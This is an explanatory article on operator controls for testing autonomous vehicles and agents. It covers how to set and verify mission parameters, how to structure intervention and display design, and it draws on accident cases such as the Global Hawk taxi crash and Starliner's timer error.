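# Operator controls for testing autonomous systems: setting the mission, monitoring status and taking manual control

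## What the operator does during a test

Operator controls are the displays and input devices through which people direct an autonomous system. An autonomous system, such as a driverless truck, an uncrewed aircraft, or a software agent that works through a job on a computer, carries out a task on its own once people delegate it. While such a system is being tested, people have to give it a task and limits, watch it, and be able to take over when it goes wrong.

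The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, has a short section on the *test user interface*. This is the set of displays and controls that a test team uses to configure, observe and intervene in a system under test. The guidebook says the interface should include "operator controls" for setting mission parameters, monitoring the system's status and taking manual control when necessary. *Mission parameters* are the settings that define the system's task, its limits and what it does when something fails. The interface should also let testers generate scenarios, inject faults such as falsified sensor readings, log data, get feedback in real time, and protect themselves with emergency stop buttons, interlocks and access controls.

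The section lists the emergency stop as a safety feature and manual control as an operator control, which is a little odd because an operator could use either in the same emergency. It also uses "overriding" to describe how testers deliberately interfere with the control algorithms to see how the system responds. For an operator, an *override* is any action that takes precedence over what the autonomous system is doing.

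The section gives no numerical design criteria, such as how quickly a stop command must take effect or how much warning an operator needs before taking manual control. For further reading, the Department refers readers to Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics and the System Usability Scale, a general questionnaire, both of which apply to almost any interface. The omission may be deliberate, because elsewhere in the guidebook the Department warns that fixed metrics in policy become outdated as technology changes and that people start aiming at the number. That warning is about policy, though, and the designer of a stop button still has to decide how quickly it must work.

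The guidebook covers systems for mainly military use that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space. It excludes commercial systems with no military purpose, as well as business software and decision aids that do not act physically. A robotaxi company or a team testing a software agent can still borrow from it.

### Why a test differs from normal operation

The operator of a system under test has no long record of how it behaves, unlike an airline pilot supervising an autopilot. The Department of Defense acknowledges that testing often has to begin before anyone fully understands the hazards, which puts an extra burden on test safety. *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), the Range Commanders Council's advisory standard for experimental drones on US test ranges, warns that a vehicle with few flight hours may have hazards and operating limits that nobody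 has identified, and emergency procedures that nobody has exercised. If a run goes wrong, the operator may therefore have to rely on a procedure that has never been used.

The software also changes from one run to the next. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies experimental software on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team can fly an AI agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. What the software is allowed to do changes too. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes tests in 2024 in which human operators locked onto targets while the AI flew the aircraft, and a later series in which the AI locked onto the targets itself. What an operator learned in earlier runs may therefore be out of date, so before each run the test team has to tell the operator which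 version is flying and what it may do on its own.

The operator is both a safeguard and a source of data. The Department wants the test interface to record human-machine interactions and operator workload. It also wants testers to evaluate the system with and without human intervention, including cases where the design relies on a person stepping in and nobody does. These two roles conflict. An operator who intervenes early ends the run before anyone learns whether the system would have recovered, but one who holds back to collect data risks a crash. The Range Commanders Council's criteria partly resolve this conflict by requiring the team to define safety limits, and a plan for monitoring them, before the test. The operator then doesn't have to weigh the value of the data during the run, at least for hazards that someone foresaw.

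### The people, and who may order a stop

The guidebook does not cover organizational roles, and titles vary from site to site. Texas A&M-RELLIS's *Standard Operating Procedures for RELLIS Research and Testing Areas* (2023), from a university proving ground, lists roles including a test conductor, a range safety officer, a safety officer and a remote pilot in charge. Four roles matter most for the controls, whatever their titles.

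- The *test director* runs the event, chooses the next test point and decides whether to go on.
- The *safety operator* watches the system and must intervene when it behaves dangerously. In road testing this person is the fallback test driver, and on the X-62A it is the safety pilot.
- The *remote operator* directs or steers the system from somewhere else over a communication link. The drone maker Anduril has shown control-room footage of staff tasking its YFQ-44A Fury, an uncrewed combat aircraft, as The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports.
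- The *range safety officer* looks after the people and property that the test could harm, and so cares less about the test's results than about where the vehicle might end up.

One person may fill two of these roles in a small test. The remote operator of an uncrewed aircraft is often also the safety operator, because a safety operator cannot ride on board.

The Range Commanders Council says the team must assign people to monitor the safety measures. These monitors may stop operations if someone doesn't follow the measures or if the vehicle exceeds a safety limit. Only the range commander or a delegate may accept a risk beyond the established criteria, and they should preferably document that decision before the mission. It seems right that people close to the vehicle may stop a test but need higher authority to continue at greater risk, because a needless stop loses a test point, while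 continuing when the test should have stopped can do much more harm.

An order to stop can take several seconds to carry out. A range safety officer who sees a drone drifting towards a boundary may have to radio the operator, who then has to hear the call, understand it and reach for the control. When danger is seconds away, the safety operator has to act without waiting for an order.

### Supervisory control

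Engineers call this kind of work *supervisory control*. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the term to how a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager.

In the strict sense, supervisory control means that one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting on them and sensing the result, with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. In a broader sense, the term also covers a computer that turns commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary display, without immediate feedback. Sheridan and Hennessy note that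 a supervisor may not know which kind of control is in use, because everything the supervisor sees and does passes through the computer. This can be dangerous in a test if the software under test also feeds the operator's display, because a fault in the software can corrupt the information the operator needs to detect it.

The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience. Of the three operator controls in the guidebook, setting mission parameters covers planning and instructing, the status display supports monitoring, and manual control is one way of intervening. None of the controls covers learning, which in a test comes mostly from the data log and the debriefing. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. That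 order suits a slow fault in a power plant, but a safety operator in a moving vehicle may have to intervene first and diagnose afterwards.

How much the operator does during a test depends on how much the system may do without approval. The Department of Defense distinguishes three arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, the system recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts while a person watches and can step in, like an operator who monitors a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody takes part once the run has begun. The corresponding terms in aviation are management by consent, management by exception and autonomous operation. Olson and Wuennenberg took these terms from the aviation researcher Charles Billings and applied them to drones in a paper from the early 2000s, *Autonomy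 Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*.

Olson and Wuennenberg give the example of a drone on a collision course. Under management by consent, the drone proposes an avoidance manoeuvre and waits for approval. The operator needs enough information and time to judge the proposal, and time pressure can make that difficult. Under management by exception, the drone manoeuvres at once and the operator may object afterwards. This removes the wait, but Olson and Wuennenberg suspect it may demand more of the operator, who has to recognize what the drone is doing and why, and then find a way to stop it. Under autonomous operation, the operator cannot override the manoeuvre, and it is unclear what a display should show. The arrangement can also differ between tasks on the same aircraft. For example, position reports could be automatic and collision avoidance manual.

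A safety operator normally works "on the loop", supervising the system and intervening when necessary. Approving every action would slow the test run and hide how the system behaves unaided, but with no human involvement the run would have to rely entirely on automatic protection.

### Four kinds of intervention

Sheridan and Hennessy use "intervening" broadly to mean breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, handle an emergency by hand, or carry out maintenance. When designing controls, it helps to separate interventions into four kinds, ordered by how much control they take from the system. This order is a working convention and does not come from a standard.

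The mildest intervention is to *change the task*. The operator enters a new waypoint or a lower speed limit, and the system stays in control. This is often hard to do. In a survey that Olson and Wuennenberg cite, pilots of highly automated aircraft reported that reprogramming the automation is often difficult when they do not want to fly by hand.

The operator's next option is to *pause* the system, which then stays switched on but holds a safe state until someone tells it to continue. A truck can stop at the roadside, and a software agent can wait before its next step. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to circle, and its fuel limits how long it can do so.

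The third task is to *take manual control*. A *takeover* is the change from autonomous to manual control. The operator can start it, or the system can prompt it with a *takeover request*, a signal that the human must assume control. The operator must be ready to steer, and the vehicle must allow manual steering. Some aircraft don't meet the second condition. When Olson and Wuennenberg wrote, the large surveillance drone Global Hawk had only a limited manual mode. They suggest that an automatic system may have to detect the problem and intervene where the operator cannot change what the vehicle does.

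The operator's most severe intervention is to *terminate* the run by cutting the power or, on a test range, by triggering a flight termination system that ends the flight, generally with the loss of the vehicle. The Range Commanders Council recommends an independent, highly reliable flight termination system when a team needs one to keep a drone inside its assigned airspace.

All four are overrides, but only the third, manual control, is a takeover. The first two work only if the system under test responds to commands, and an operator who no longer trusts the software has little reason to count on that. Independence from the software therefore matters most for manual control and termination, which should reach the brakes or the engine even when the software has failed. A milder override can be more dangerous than a severe one. Cutting the power to a slow warehouse robot harms nobody, while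 pausing a truck in a motorway lane could be worse than steering it. An operator need not try the milder kinds first.

### One run from start to finish

The following invented run shows the order of steps in a test. It builds on a Department of Defense example in which a ground vehicle detects a construction crew, pulls over and signals a remote operator, who steers it through the roadworks.

A driverless truck will carry cargo around a closed test road, with a safety operator in the cab and a remote operator in a control room. Before the start, the team enters the mission parameters: the route, a speed limit of 40 kilometres an hour, a boundary around the site, and an instruction to pull over at roadworks or if the truck loses the radio link. The display in the cab shows the speed, the planned path and the *mode*, the state that determines which functions the system controls and which the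 human controls. The truck sets off in autonomous mode.

The test goes to plan at the first roadworks. The truck detects the crew, pulls over and sends a takeover request. The remote operator checks the camera picture, takes control, steers through the open lane at walking pace and switches the truck back to autonomous mode.

At the second roadworks, the software does not recognize the cones because they stand in an unusual pattern. The system does not request a takeover because it has not detected its own failure, which makes this a *silent failure*. The display still shows autonomous mode at 38 kilometres an hour, with the planned path running straight through the closed lane. The safety operator notices that the path on the screen does not match the cones on the road, and brakes. The braking is an override that also disengages the software, and because the operator is now steering, the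 event becomes a takeover. Engineers measure takeover time from a request to the operator's first deliberate input, so this event has no takeover time, although how quickly the operator noticed the problem mattered a great deal. The test director stops the run and the team saves the log.

The safety pilot on the X-62A has more help. Pilots aboard can disengage the AI agent, as The Aviationist reports, but the aircraft also has a form of *runtime assurance*, an independent monitor that switches to a safe behaviour when the system under test is about to break a limit. The monitor watches more than 200 limits, according to the trade publication The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the monitor disengages the experimental software and stabilizes the aircraft before transferring control to the safety pilot. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission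 systems upgrades* describes tests of further safety rules, which keep an autonomous vehicle within operational limits set by its users. Rules of that kind would hold the truck to its ceiling of 40 kilometres an hour even if the driving software commanded a higher speed, but they would not have helped at the cones, where the truck was within every limit that had been entered.

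## Setting and checking mission parameters

A monitor that holds a truck to 40 kilometres an hour is useful only if 40 is the right limit. The test team can choose the wrong limit, mistype it or leave an unsuitable default in place, and the truck can receive it incorrectly. In two test failures, one with a drone in 1999 and one with a space capsule in 2019, the vehicle correctly followed settings that were wrong.

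The Department of Defense guidebook has no procedure for entering or checking mission parameters, so a test team has to develop its own. It helps to sort the parameters first, because they go wrong in different ways.

### Four groups of parameters

| Group | What it settles | Example for a driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Where the system goes, in what order and how fast | Two laps of the test road with a stop at the depot |
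| Limits | The area, altitude, speed and weather it must stay within | 40 kilometres an hour, the site boundary, no driving in fog |
| Contingency settings | What it does when something fails | Pull over after five seconds without a radio link |
| Authority | What it may do without asking | Steer around a parked car, but ask before using the oncoming lane |

An error in the task usually shows within minutes, because the vehicle carries out the task on every run. A wrong limit can go unnoticed for months, until the vehicle first reaches it. A wrong contingency setting stays hidden until something fails and the setting is needed. Too much authority is even harder to notice, because a system that acts without requesting approval can look as if it is working well.

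The groups of parameters also overlap in practice. Planners code the waypoints that make up a Global Hawk's route weeks before the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The aircraft's software follows the "stitched" waypoints automatically. The "unstitched" ones are in effect contingency settings, because the aircraft uses them only if a pilot selects them, for example to divert to another airfield.

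A mission can have hundreds of contingency settings. Before NASA flew a Predator B drone over wildfires in 2007, its planners selected more than 280 emergency landing sites based on how far the aircraft could glide from about 23,000 feet, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Any of those sites could contain a mistake, even though nobody expects to use most of them.

Unlike the other parameters, authority has no sensible numeric range, so the team can only list permitted actions and make the system request approval for any other action. For a software agent, the list might name the files, accounts and network addresses it may use, and one wrong entry could let a test reach real systems.

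### From entry to lock

A careful team sets the parameters in eight steps: enter them, check units and ranges, check the values against one another, preview them, have a second person check them, upload them, read them back and lock them. This sequence is practical and does not come from a standard.

Drawing a boundary on a map keeps the operator from swapping latitude and longitude, an easy mistake when typing coordinates. The screen should show every value that the planning software fills in automatically, because otherwise nobody will check those values. Dangerous commands should be hard to trigger by accident. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a Federal Aviation Administration review of US military drones, describes a Predator pilot who accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. On the same type of drone,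 the key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine.

The software then *checks units and ranges*. If an operator means to limit a truck to 40 kilometres an hour but enters 40 on a screen that expects miles an hour, the truck could drive at 64 kilometres an hour. A range check that accepts anything up to 80 would miss the mistake, so the software should store the unit with the number and show both. The range also has to fit the phase of the run. A speed of 155 knots, about 287 kilometres an hour, is reasonable for a large drone descending to land but far too fast for one that is taxiing.

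The software also has to check the values against one another, because individually valid values can conflict. For example, the return point may lie outside the boundary, or the drone may run out of fuel before the lost-link timer expires. A new speed limit may also require a new stopping distance.

Next the team *previews the run in simulation*, preferably with the same software that will control the vehicle. The preview should include the contingencies as well as the planned route. A plan with 280 emergency landings has too many for a person to watch, so the computer has to run them all and pick out the unusual results for a person to review.

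A second person then checks the mission plan. This works better if that person first works out what the values should be from the written test plan, because someone who only reads through a colleague's finished screen will tend to agree with it.

After the upload, the operator reads back the values held by the system. The control station has to retrieve the stored values from the vehicle and compare them with the approved ones, because displaying its own copy again would not show what the vehicle holds. A successful read-back means that the values arrived intact, but the earlier checks are still needed because an incorrect value, such as a wrong speed, can also arrive intact.

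Finally, the operator locks the parameter set and gives it a version number. Nobody can then change a value without opening a recorded edit. After even a small edit, the whole set should go through the automatic checks again, because changing one value can make another unsafe.

### How far inside the boundary to start stopping

The relation between speed and boundary is worth working out. Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for the edge of the test area and an automatic monitor has to stop it in time. The margin is the distance inside the boundary at which the monitor must act:

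margin = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + position error

The vehicle covers the first distance before its brakes take effect and the second while it is braking. The last term allows for the vehicle being closer to the edge than its navigation system indicates. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds, braking of 3 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the terms are:

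- distance during the delay: 20 × 1.5 = 30 metres
- braking distance: 20² / (2 × 3) ≈ 67 metres
- position error: 5 metres

The margin is about 102 metres. On a site 200 metres wide, a vehicle crossing from one side to the other at that speed would have to start stopping just before the middle. The team can also use the formula to find the highest safe speed for a given distance. If only 50 metres are available, that speed is about 12.5 metres per second, or 45 kilometres an hour.

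The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 metres per second the margin is about 332 metres, more than three times as much. By the same formula, the truck needs a margin of about 42 metres at 40 kilometres an hour, but about 85 if the unit mistake sends it out at 40 miles an hour. If the team had set the monitor to act 50 metres inside the boundary, the mistake could have put the truck 35 metres outside it. Both settings would have looked normal on the screen, and the team could have found the problem only by checking one against the other.

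The delay has to include detection, processing, any radio link and the time the brakes take to build up. If a person has to notice the problem and press a button, each second they take adds 20 metres to the margin. A wet surface that halves the braking deceleration raises the margin from 102 to about 168 metres. A fixed-wing aircraft has to turn away instead of braking, and in a 90-degree turn it moves forward by one turning radius, which is its speed squared divided by its sideways acceleration. With a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the margin is also about 168 metres, before any allowance for wind.

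The Department of Defense says that defining a safety boundary with several dimensions and testing it in real time is a significant challenge. The formula has only one dimension, so a truck on a slope with a shifting load can be unsafe well inside its margin. A team should therefore enter the worst values it expects rather than typical ones.

### The Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots

On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk on a test flight developed a temperature problem in its electronics bay, and its crew commanded an early return to Edwards Air Force Base in California. Drezner and Leonard (2002) explain in *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the flight tests, that the command put the aircraft into contingency mode. Heavy air traffic at Edwards then forced it onto a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. It landed normally and came to a full stop. When it began to taxi,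 it accelerated until it could no longer turn, ran off the runway into the desert sand and collapsed its nose gear.

Published explanations of the Global Hawk taxi accident seem to disagree. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* attributes it to a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots, which sounds like a bad order from a person. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, a report for the trade publication Inside Defense, says Air Force investigators blamed a software glitch. Drezner and Leonard call the accident a mission planning failure.

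*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes a mission plan in which the planning software set a taxi speed of 155 knots. The software applied this speed between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a set amount. The rule was meant for descents, and the developers did not anticipate that two taxi waypoints on the ground could differ by that much. Two waypoints in this plan did, and the crew did not know about the 155-knot speed when the aircraft received the command to taxi.

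All three explanations therefore fit the same chain of events. Nobody had chosen the commanded taxi speed of 155 knots. It came from a software rule that worked as designed but was wrong for use on the ground. The error was not caught because, as Drezner and Leonard report, nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency. Williams called the problem a software bug in 2004 and wrote in 2006 that the software had performed as designed. Both descriptions are fair, since the mistake was in the rule itself.

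The accounts still differ on some details. Williams has the aircraft landing at an alternate airport, while RAND and Aviation Week place the accident at Edwards. Williams probably mistook an alternate plan for an alternate airport. Drezner and Leonard compare the fatal manoeuvre to a turn after takeoff, whereas Williams traces the speed to a descent. Williams's account of the mechanism is probably better, because he had obtained the Air Force's complete accident report for his earlier review.

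The planners were also overworked. Drezner and Leonard report that a mission plan took weeks or months, and that test staff had five or more in progress at any time. The Air Force planning system that the Global Hawk software had to work with was not designed for long missions with hundreds of waypoints. The contractors knew when they bid that a planning system fit for sustained operations would cost significantly more, and the programme deliberately put off the expense. Members of the Air Force squadron that helped with the planning said afterwards that they had expected a breakdown. After the accident, flying stopped until March 2000. The accident also damaged the programme's remaining camera system. A stray termination signal had already destroyed another Global Hawk and its sensors in March 1999.

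A carefully designed range check would have been the easiest way to catch the error. It would have needed a separate limit for taxi speed, because a single limit for all speeds would have allowed 155 knots. It would also have needed to run on the finished plan, after the software had filled in its own values, because nobody typed the number. Simulating the secondary contingency plan would have revealed the problem too. Williams suggests showing the crew the intended taxi speed, which could have worked as a last defence if somebody had read it before the aircraft moved.

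### Starliner's mission timer

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On 20 December 2019 it launched on an Atlas V rocket for an uncrewed orbital test. After separating from the rocket, it had to carry out several manoeuvres at set times on its mission timer, which counts from launch.

The Starliner capsule set its clock from the rocket's nearly 11 hours before launch, according to NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), an update that also covers the Starliner investigation. NASA later explained that the rocket sets the correct launch time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. A coding error had made Starliner synchronize its clock before then, so it copied an incorrect time.

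As a result, the capsule followed instructions for the wrong part of the mission. It should have fired its engines for 40 seconds to set off towards the station. According to Aviation Week's *Timer Glitch Scuttles Starliner ISS Docking*, it instead behaved as if the burn were over and fired its thrusters to hold a precise position, which used up propellant.

Flight controllers saw the problem and tried to order the burn themselves. Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, said on launch day that their commands arrived a little too late, apparently because the capsule was between two relay satellites. *How Bad Luck Foiled Efforts to Get Starliner Back on Course* records that he stressed this was preliminary. SpaceNews reports that Jim Chilton of Boeing also mentioned a handover between satellites. NASA's later review found an intermittent fault in the link from the ground to the capsule and traced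 it to radio interference. NASA said the fault hampered control during the mission but did not tie it to the missed burn, so the handover, the interference or both may have delayed the first commands.

Controllers eventually got the capsule into a stable orbit, but it had used too much propellant to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch. Controllers could correct a wrong parameter after launch only by radio, and the link was poor when they needed it.

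A read-back would have caught this error in time only if the team had done it after the terminal count set the launch time and before liftoff, while they could still stop the countdown. An earlier check, made just after the capsule copied the timer from the rocket's clock, would have shown the two in perfect agreement. The capsule could also have rejected an elapsed time of many hours when it separated from the rocket, since the ascent takes minutes, but its software would then have needed another way to find the right time.

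A simulation could also have caught the error, but only if the simulated rocket started with the wrong time, as the real one did. NASA found that the error could have been detected before flight but had got past several safeguards. Its 61 corrective actions for the mission's software errors included end-to-end testing with simulations or emulators close enough to the real flight system to reveal such faults. The full review, which also covered the radio link, ended with 80 recommendations, according to AVweb's *NASA Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review*.

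The list of mission parameters should include values that the system takes from other machines. An operator might easily leave out the timer, for example, because nobody enters it.

### Changing values during a run

Operators need to be able to edit a mission after a run has started, although forbidding edits would be simpler. One operator told RAND's researchers that Global Hawk's designers expected people to use it like a wind-up toy. But the test squadron learned to make the aircraft photograph targets that were not in its mission plan, and this became one of the features users valued most. On the Starliner flight, the timer fault led NASA and Boeing to review the remaining phases of the mission. They found another software error, in the sequence for discarding the service module, and corrected it before the capsule came home. NASA says that intervention from the ground kept both Starliner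 errors from causing the loss of the vehicle.

When an operator edits a parameter during a run, the vehicle keeps moving and there is less time to check the change. The safest edit is to choose an alternative that the team checked beforehand, such as a diversion point already in the plan. An alternative that nobody has validated doesn't offer this protection, as the Global Hawk case showed. If the operator enters a value that nobody prepared, the automatic checks can still run in full, but the simulation may have to be limited to the next few minutes. If even that takes too long, the operator should pause the system before making the edit.

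Tightening a limit generally needs less scrutiny than loosening it. A lower speed limit for the truck can take effect at once, while a higher one should wait until a second person has checked it. One exception is shrinking the boundary while the truck is outside the new line, which may make the truck brake hard where nobody expects it. Values that depend on each other should also change together, since a new speed limit with the old stopping margin may be worse than either the old pair or the new pair.

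The control station and the vehicle can also end up with different values. For example, if an operator lowers the speed limit from 40 to 30 but the message never reaches the truck, the display may show 30 while the truck continues at 40. The display should therefore show the requested value separately from the value the vehicle last confirmed, along with how old that confirmation is.

Williams describes a worse case with the Army's Shadow drone. After one Shadow had a landing accident, the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. Its damaged antenna could not receive the command, and the control station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgement. The crew then took control of another Shadow that was coming in to land. The pending command went to that aircraft, which crashed after its engine stopped. The display had not clearly shown that the command was still pending, and the crew had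 skipped steps on the checklist for taking over an aircraft. It would be safer to address each command to one vehicle and make it expire after a few seconds.

Every parameter edit needs a new version number in the log, along with the old and new values, the name of the person who made the change, the software version, and the times when the operator sent the edit and the vehicle confirmed it. If a truck leaves the road at 14:32, engineers can then find out which speed limit it had loaded, even if the parameters had been edited several times since the team approved them that morning.

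### The cost of checking

Test teams have good reason to resist extra checks, because checks take time and people who have found nothing wrong in a hundred plans will read the next one less carefully. The Global Hawk accident supports this objection. Planners took three to five weeks to write and validate a plan, with ten days set aside for validation, according to the accident report that Williams quotes. They still missed the error in the taxi speed. Another check by the same overworked people might have added a day and found nothing.

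Going more slowly might still have helped. After the accident, the Air Force Flight Test Center took charge of the tests and immediately changed the rules. Some participants told RAND that the centre might have avoided the accident, because it knew the lessons of earlier programmes and would have followed a more structured process. The military command trying out the aircraft complained of more bureaucracy and rules.

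Automatic range checks avoid much of this dispute. They take almost no time, and they work as well on the hundredth plan as on the first. People can easily miss a number that a computer would catch, as happened before an MQ-9 drone crash described by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Before takeoff, the crew chief and the pilot both overlooked a gauge for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It showed between 6.5 and 7.0 degrees instead of −1.0. A simple automatic comparison could have kept the drone on the ground, but warnings appeared only as it gathered speed, when it had already reached the point where it lifts its nose to take off.

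Range checks can also catch errors that nobody foresaw. The Global Hawk developers did not imagine that taxi waypoints could trigger a descent speed, but to set a check against it, they only needed to know that the aircraft should never taxi at 155 knots.

Somebody still has to choose the ranges, and tests often push a system beyond its normal limits on purpose. If the ranges are too narrow, operators will get used to overriding the warnings, and the automatic check will become as routine as the human one. A team can allow exceptions for a single run and log a reason and a name for each. Automatic checks also can't catch a plausible value that isn't the one the test director wanted. Because the computer checks ranges and units, the second person has time to look for such errors and review the contingency plans.

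## Showing the operator what the system is doing

Once a run starts, the operator has to judge whether the system is still following the plan, using a status display and, in a cab, the view through the windscreen. The Department of Defense guidance on the test interface doesn't list what the operator should see. Displaying whatever the vehicle already transmits is easy, but it can fill several screens and still omit information the operator needs to brake in time.

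### Starting from the operator's decisions

A display works better when it is designed around the decisions the operator may have to make. The safety operator in the driverless truck can keep watching, change the task, pause the truck, brake or steer. To decide whether to brake, the operator needs to know where the truck is about to go, whether the software has detected what lies ahead, and how much room is left. Engine temperature doesn't affect that decision, so it can go on another page.

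Human-factors researchers call what the operator needs to have in mind *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley's widely used definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the truck example, perceiving meant seeing the unusual row of cones and the planned path on the screen. Understanding meant realizing that the path ran through the closed lane. Projecting meant knowing that at 38 kilometres an hour, with the cones 50 metres away, the truck would reach them in under five seconds. A display that shows only a camera picture and the speed helps the operator with perceiving, but not with understanding or projecting.

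In a 2014 model for the US Army Research Laboratory, Jessie Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to what an automated system should disclose about itself, which designers call *transparency*. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, summarize the model's three levels as the system's purpose and intention, the reasons for its advice, and the outcome it projects. The truck's display might show that it is heading for the depot in the left lane, that it has detected no obstacle, and that it expects to pass the next marker at 38 kilometres an hour. In a silent failure, the display would match the truck's own data even though the truck was about to hit the cones. Transparency therefore makes the operator aware of the situation only if the operator can compare the display with the road.

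In *Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions*, Massie, Nehme and Cummings (2007) describe a four-step method for listing what a display should show, based on the decisions its operator has to make. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on control stations for the Littoral Combat Ship, a US Navy vessel for coastal waters.

1. Describe a representative mission. In theirs, an operator on the ship supervises several autonomous vehicles that map a harbour floor, destroy mines and watch for threats, so that a special forces team can land deep inside a bay.
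2. Draw the event flow, a set of diagrams of what the operator does and decides, in order. An alert about a vehicle's health or a possible target can interrupt any of these tasks, so the diagrams also cover how the operator works out what to do next afterwards.
3. Draw a decision ladder for each hard decision, which breaks it into smaller steps. To choose a vehicle for a new task, the operator specifies the capability and the place, and the computer lists suitable vehicles nearby. The operator then favours those with the most time to spare, and after that those whose present task has similar or lower priority.
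4. Write down what the operator needs to know at each step, link it to the step that needs it, and sort the requirements from the event flow by Endsley's three levels. For the choice of vehicle, the display needs each candidate's schedule, spare time, task priority and equipment health.

The result was 135 requirements in 15 groups. The operator needs only seven of the groups at all times: vehicle locations, boundaries, sensor coverage, communications, orders, schedules, and the state of the operator's own vehicles. The others apply when the operator reaches a particular task or when a particular event occurs. Some items in the seven permanent groups are also needed only under certain conditions. For example, the operator always needs to see the coverage of a communication link, but needs its probability of success only once the link is active.

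Massie and colleagues derived the list by analysis and do not report testing it with operators. The list also has no entry for whether a person or the software is steering, presumably because the operators in this mission direct vehicles through orders and waypoints. A test team whose safety operator can take over steering would have to add that entry, and would notice it was missing only if the team's scenario included a takeover.

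Asking operators which display they want is a poor substitute for this work. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems about their tasks and what they expected automation to do. They did not ask for opinions on display designs, because their earlier research had found that even experts have unreliable intuitions about which displays work. They also criticize keeping an old display when the job has changed from flying one vehicle to supervising several. A team could ask its safety operators what they had to decide in their last ten runs and what information they lacked at the time.

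### Six things to show

For a safety operator, this analysis usually gives six elements. Published requirements determine some of how to present them, and the rest is a matter of judgement.

The display should state the current mode and who controls each function, in words and always in the same place. If control is split, for example when the software steers and a person brakes, each function should have its own line. The display should change only when the vehicle confirms the change. Otherwise the operator may wait for the software to brake after it has already handed over the brakes. NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces*, part of the agency's human-systems standard for spacecraft, requires an explicit command to switch between simulation, test and operational modes. A ground team needs the same rule if it uses one control station for both a simulated truck and the real one.

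The display can show the system's present goal and next action by drawing the planned path on the map or camera picture, with a few words such as "left turn in 60 metres". If operators cannot see the next action, they can spot a bad decision only when the vehicle begins to carry it out.

*The margin to each limit.* The display should show how many seconds remain before the vehicle must start braking, as well as its distance from the boundary. With the figures from the boundary calculation above, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second must start braking 102 metres inside the edge. At 150 metres from the boundary, it has only 48 metres, or 2.4 seconds, before that point. NASA requires critical data to be shown in a form that the crew can use without mental arithmetic or relying on memory. Massie and colleagues would show a vehicle's limitations only when it is likely to exceed a safe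 region, which saves screen space on a routine mission. In a test that deliberately approaches a limit, it seems safer to display the margin throughout.

The display can summarize the vehicle's health in one line that expands into a list of equipment. The line should describe the consequence of a fault, such as "braking distance one third longer", because an operator who sees only a fault code has to diagnose it while the vehicle keeps moving. Massie and colleagues ask for the probability that a damaged vehicle can still complete its assigned action, including a return to base.

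A frozen picture of an empty road looks just like a live one, so NASA requires a visible sign when a value is stale, missing, unavailable or unknown. The display can grey out the old value and count the seconds since the last update. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour is 33 metres past the position it reported three seconds ago.

Wherever possible, the display should show uncertainty about something physical, such as a ring around the vehicle's position that grows as navigation gets worse. Without the ring, a vehicle that could be five metres over the boundary appears as a dot inside it. A single confidence percentage for the whole system is harder to use, and it may well be high after a failure the system hasn't detected.

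The display also has to update quickly. NASA allows no more than 50 milliseconds between a change in the vehicle's motion and its appearance on the screen when a crew uses the information to fly by hand or to monitor time-critical automatic flight control. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second covers one metre in that time. Other controls must acknowledge an input quickly. NASA explains that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous and one within 1.0 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, while slower responses lead people to enter the same command again. The vehicle must still send its own confirmation. A military programme would also have to consult MIL-STD-1472, the Defense Department's general standard for human engineering.

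### A number without its range

On 18 January 2023, the crew of the MQ-9 drone mentioned earlier were preparing a flight from Southern California Logistics Airport to test operating procedures. During the preflight checks, they could see the decisive value, an angle of attack of at least 6.5 degrees instead of −1.0.

Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) reports that the drone had already reached its takeoff speed of 78 knots when the warnings came. The sensor operator, who had not called out that speed, then called for the crew to abort. The drone left the ground anyway, and the pilot told the sensor operator to cut the link between it and the ground terminal. The drone rose no higher than 18 feet, hit the runway and veered into the dirt, and its three landing gears collapsed. The damage was estimated at $16.1 million.

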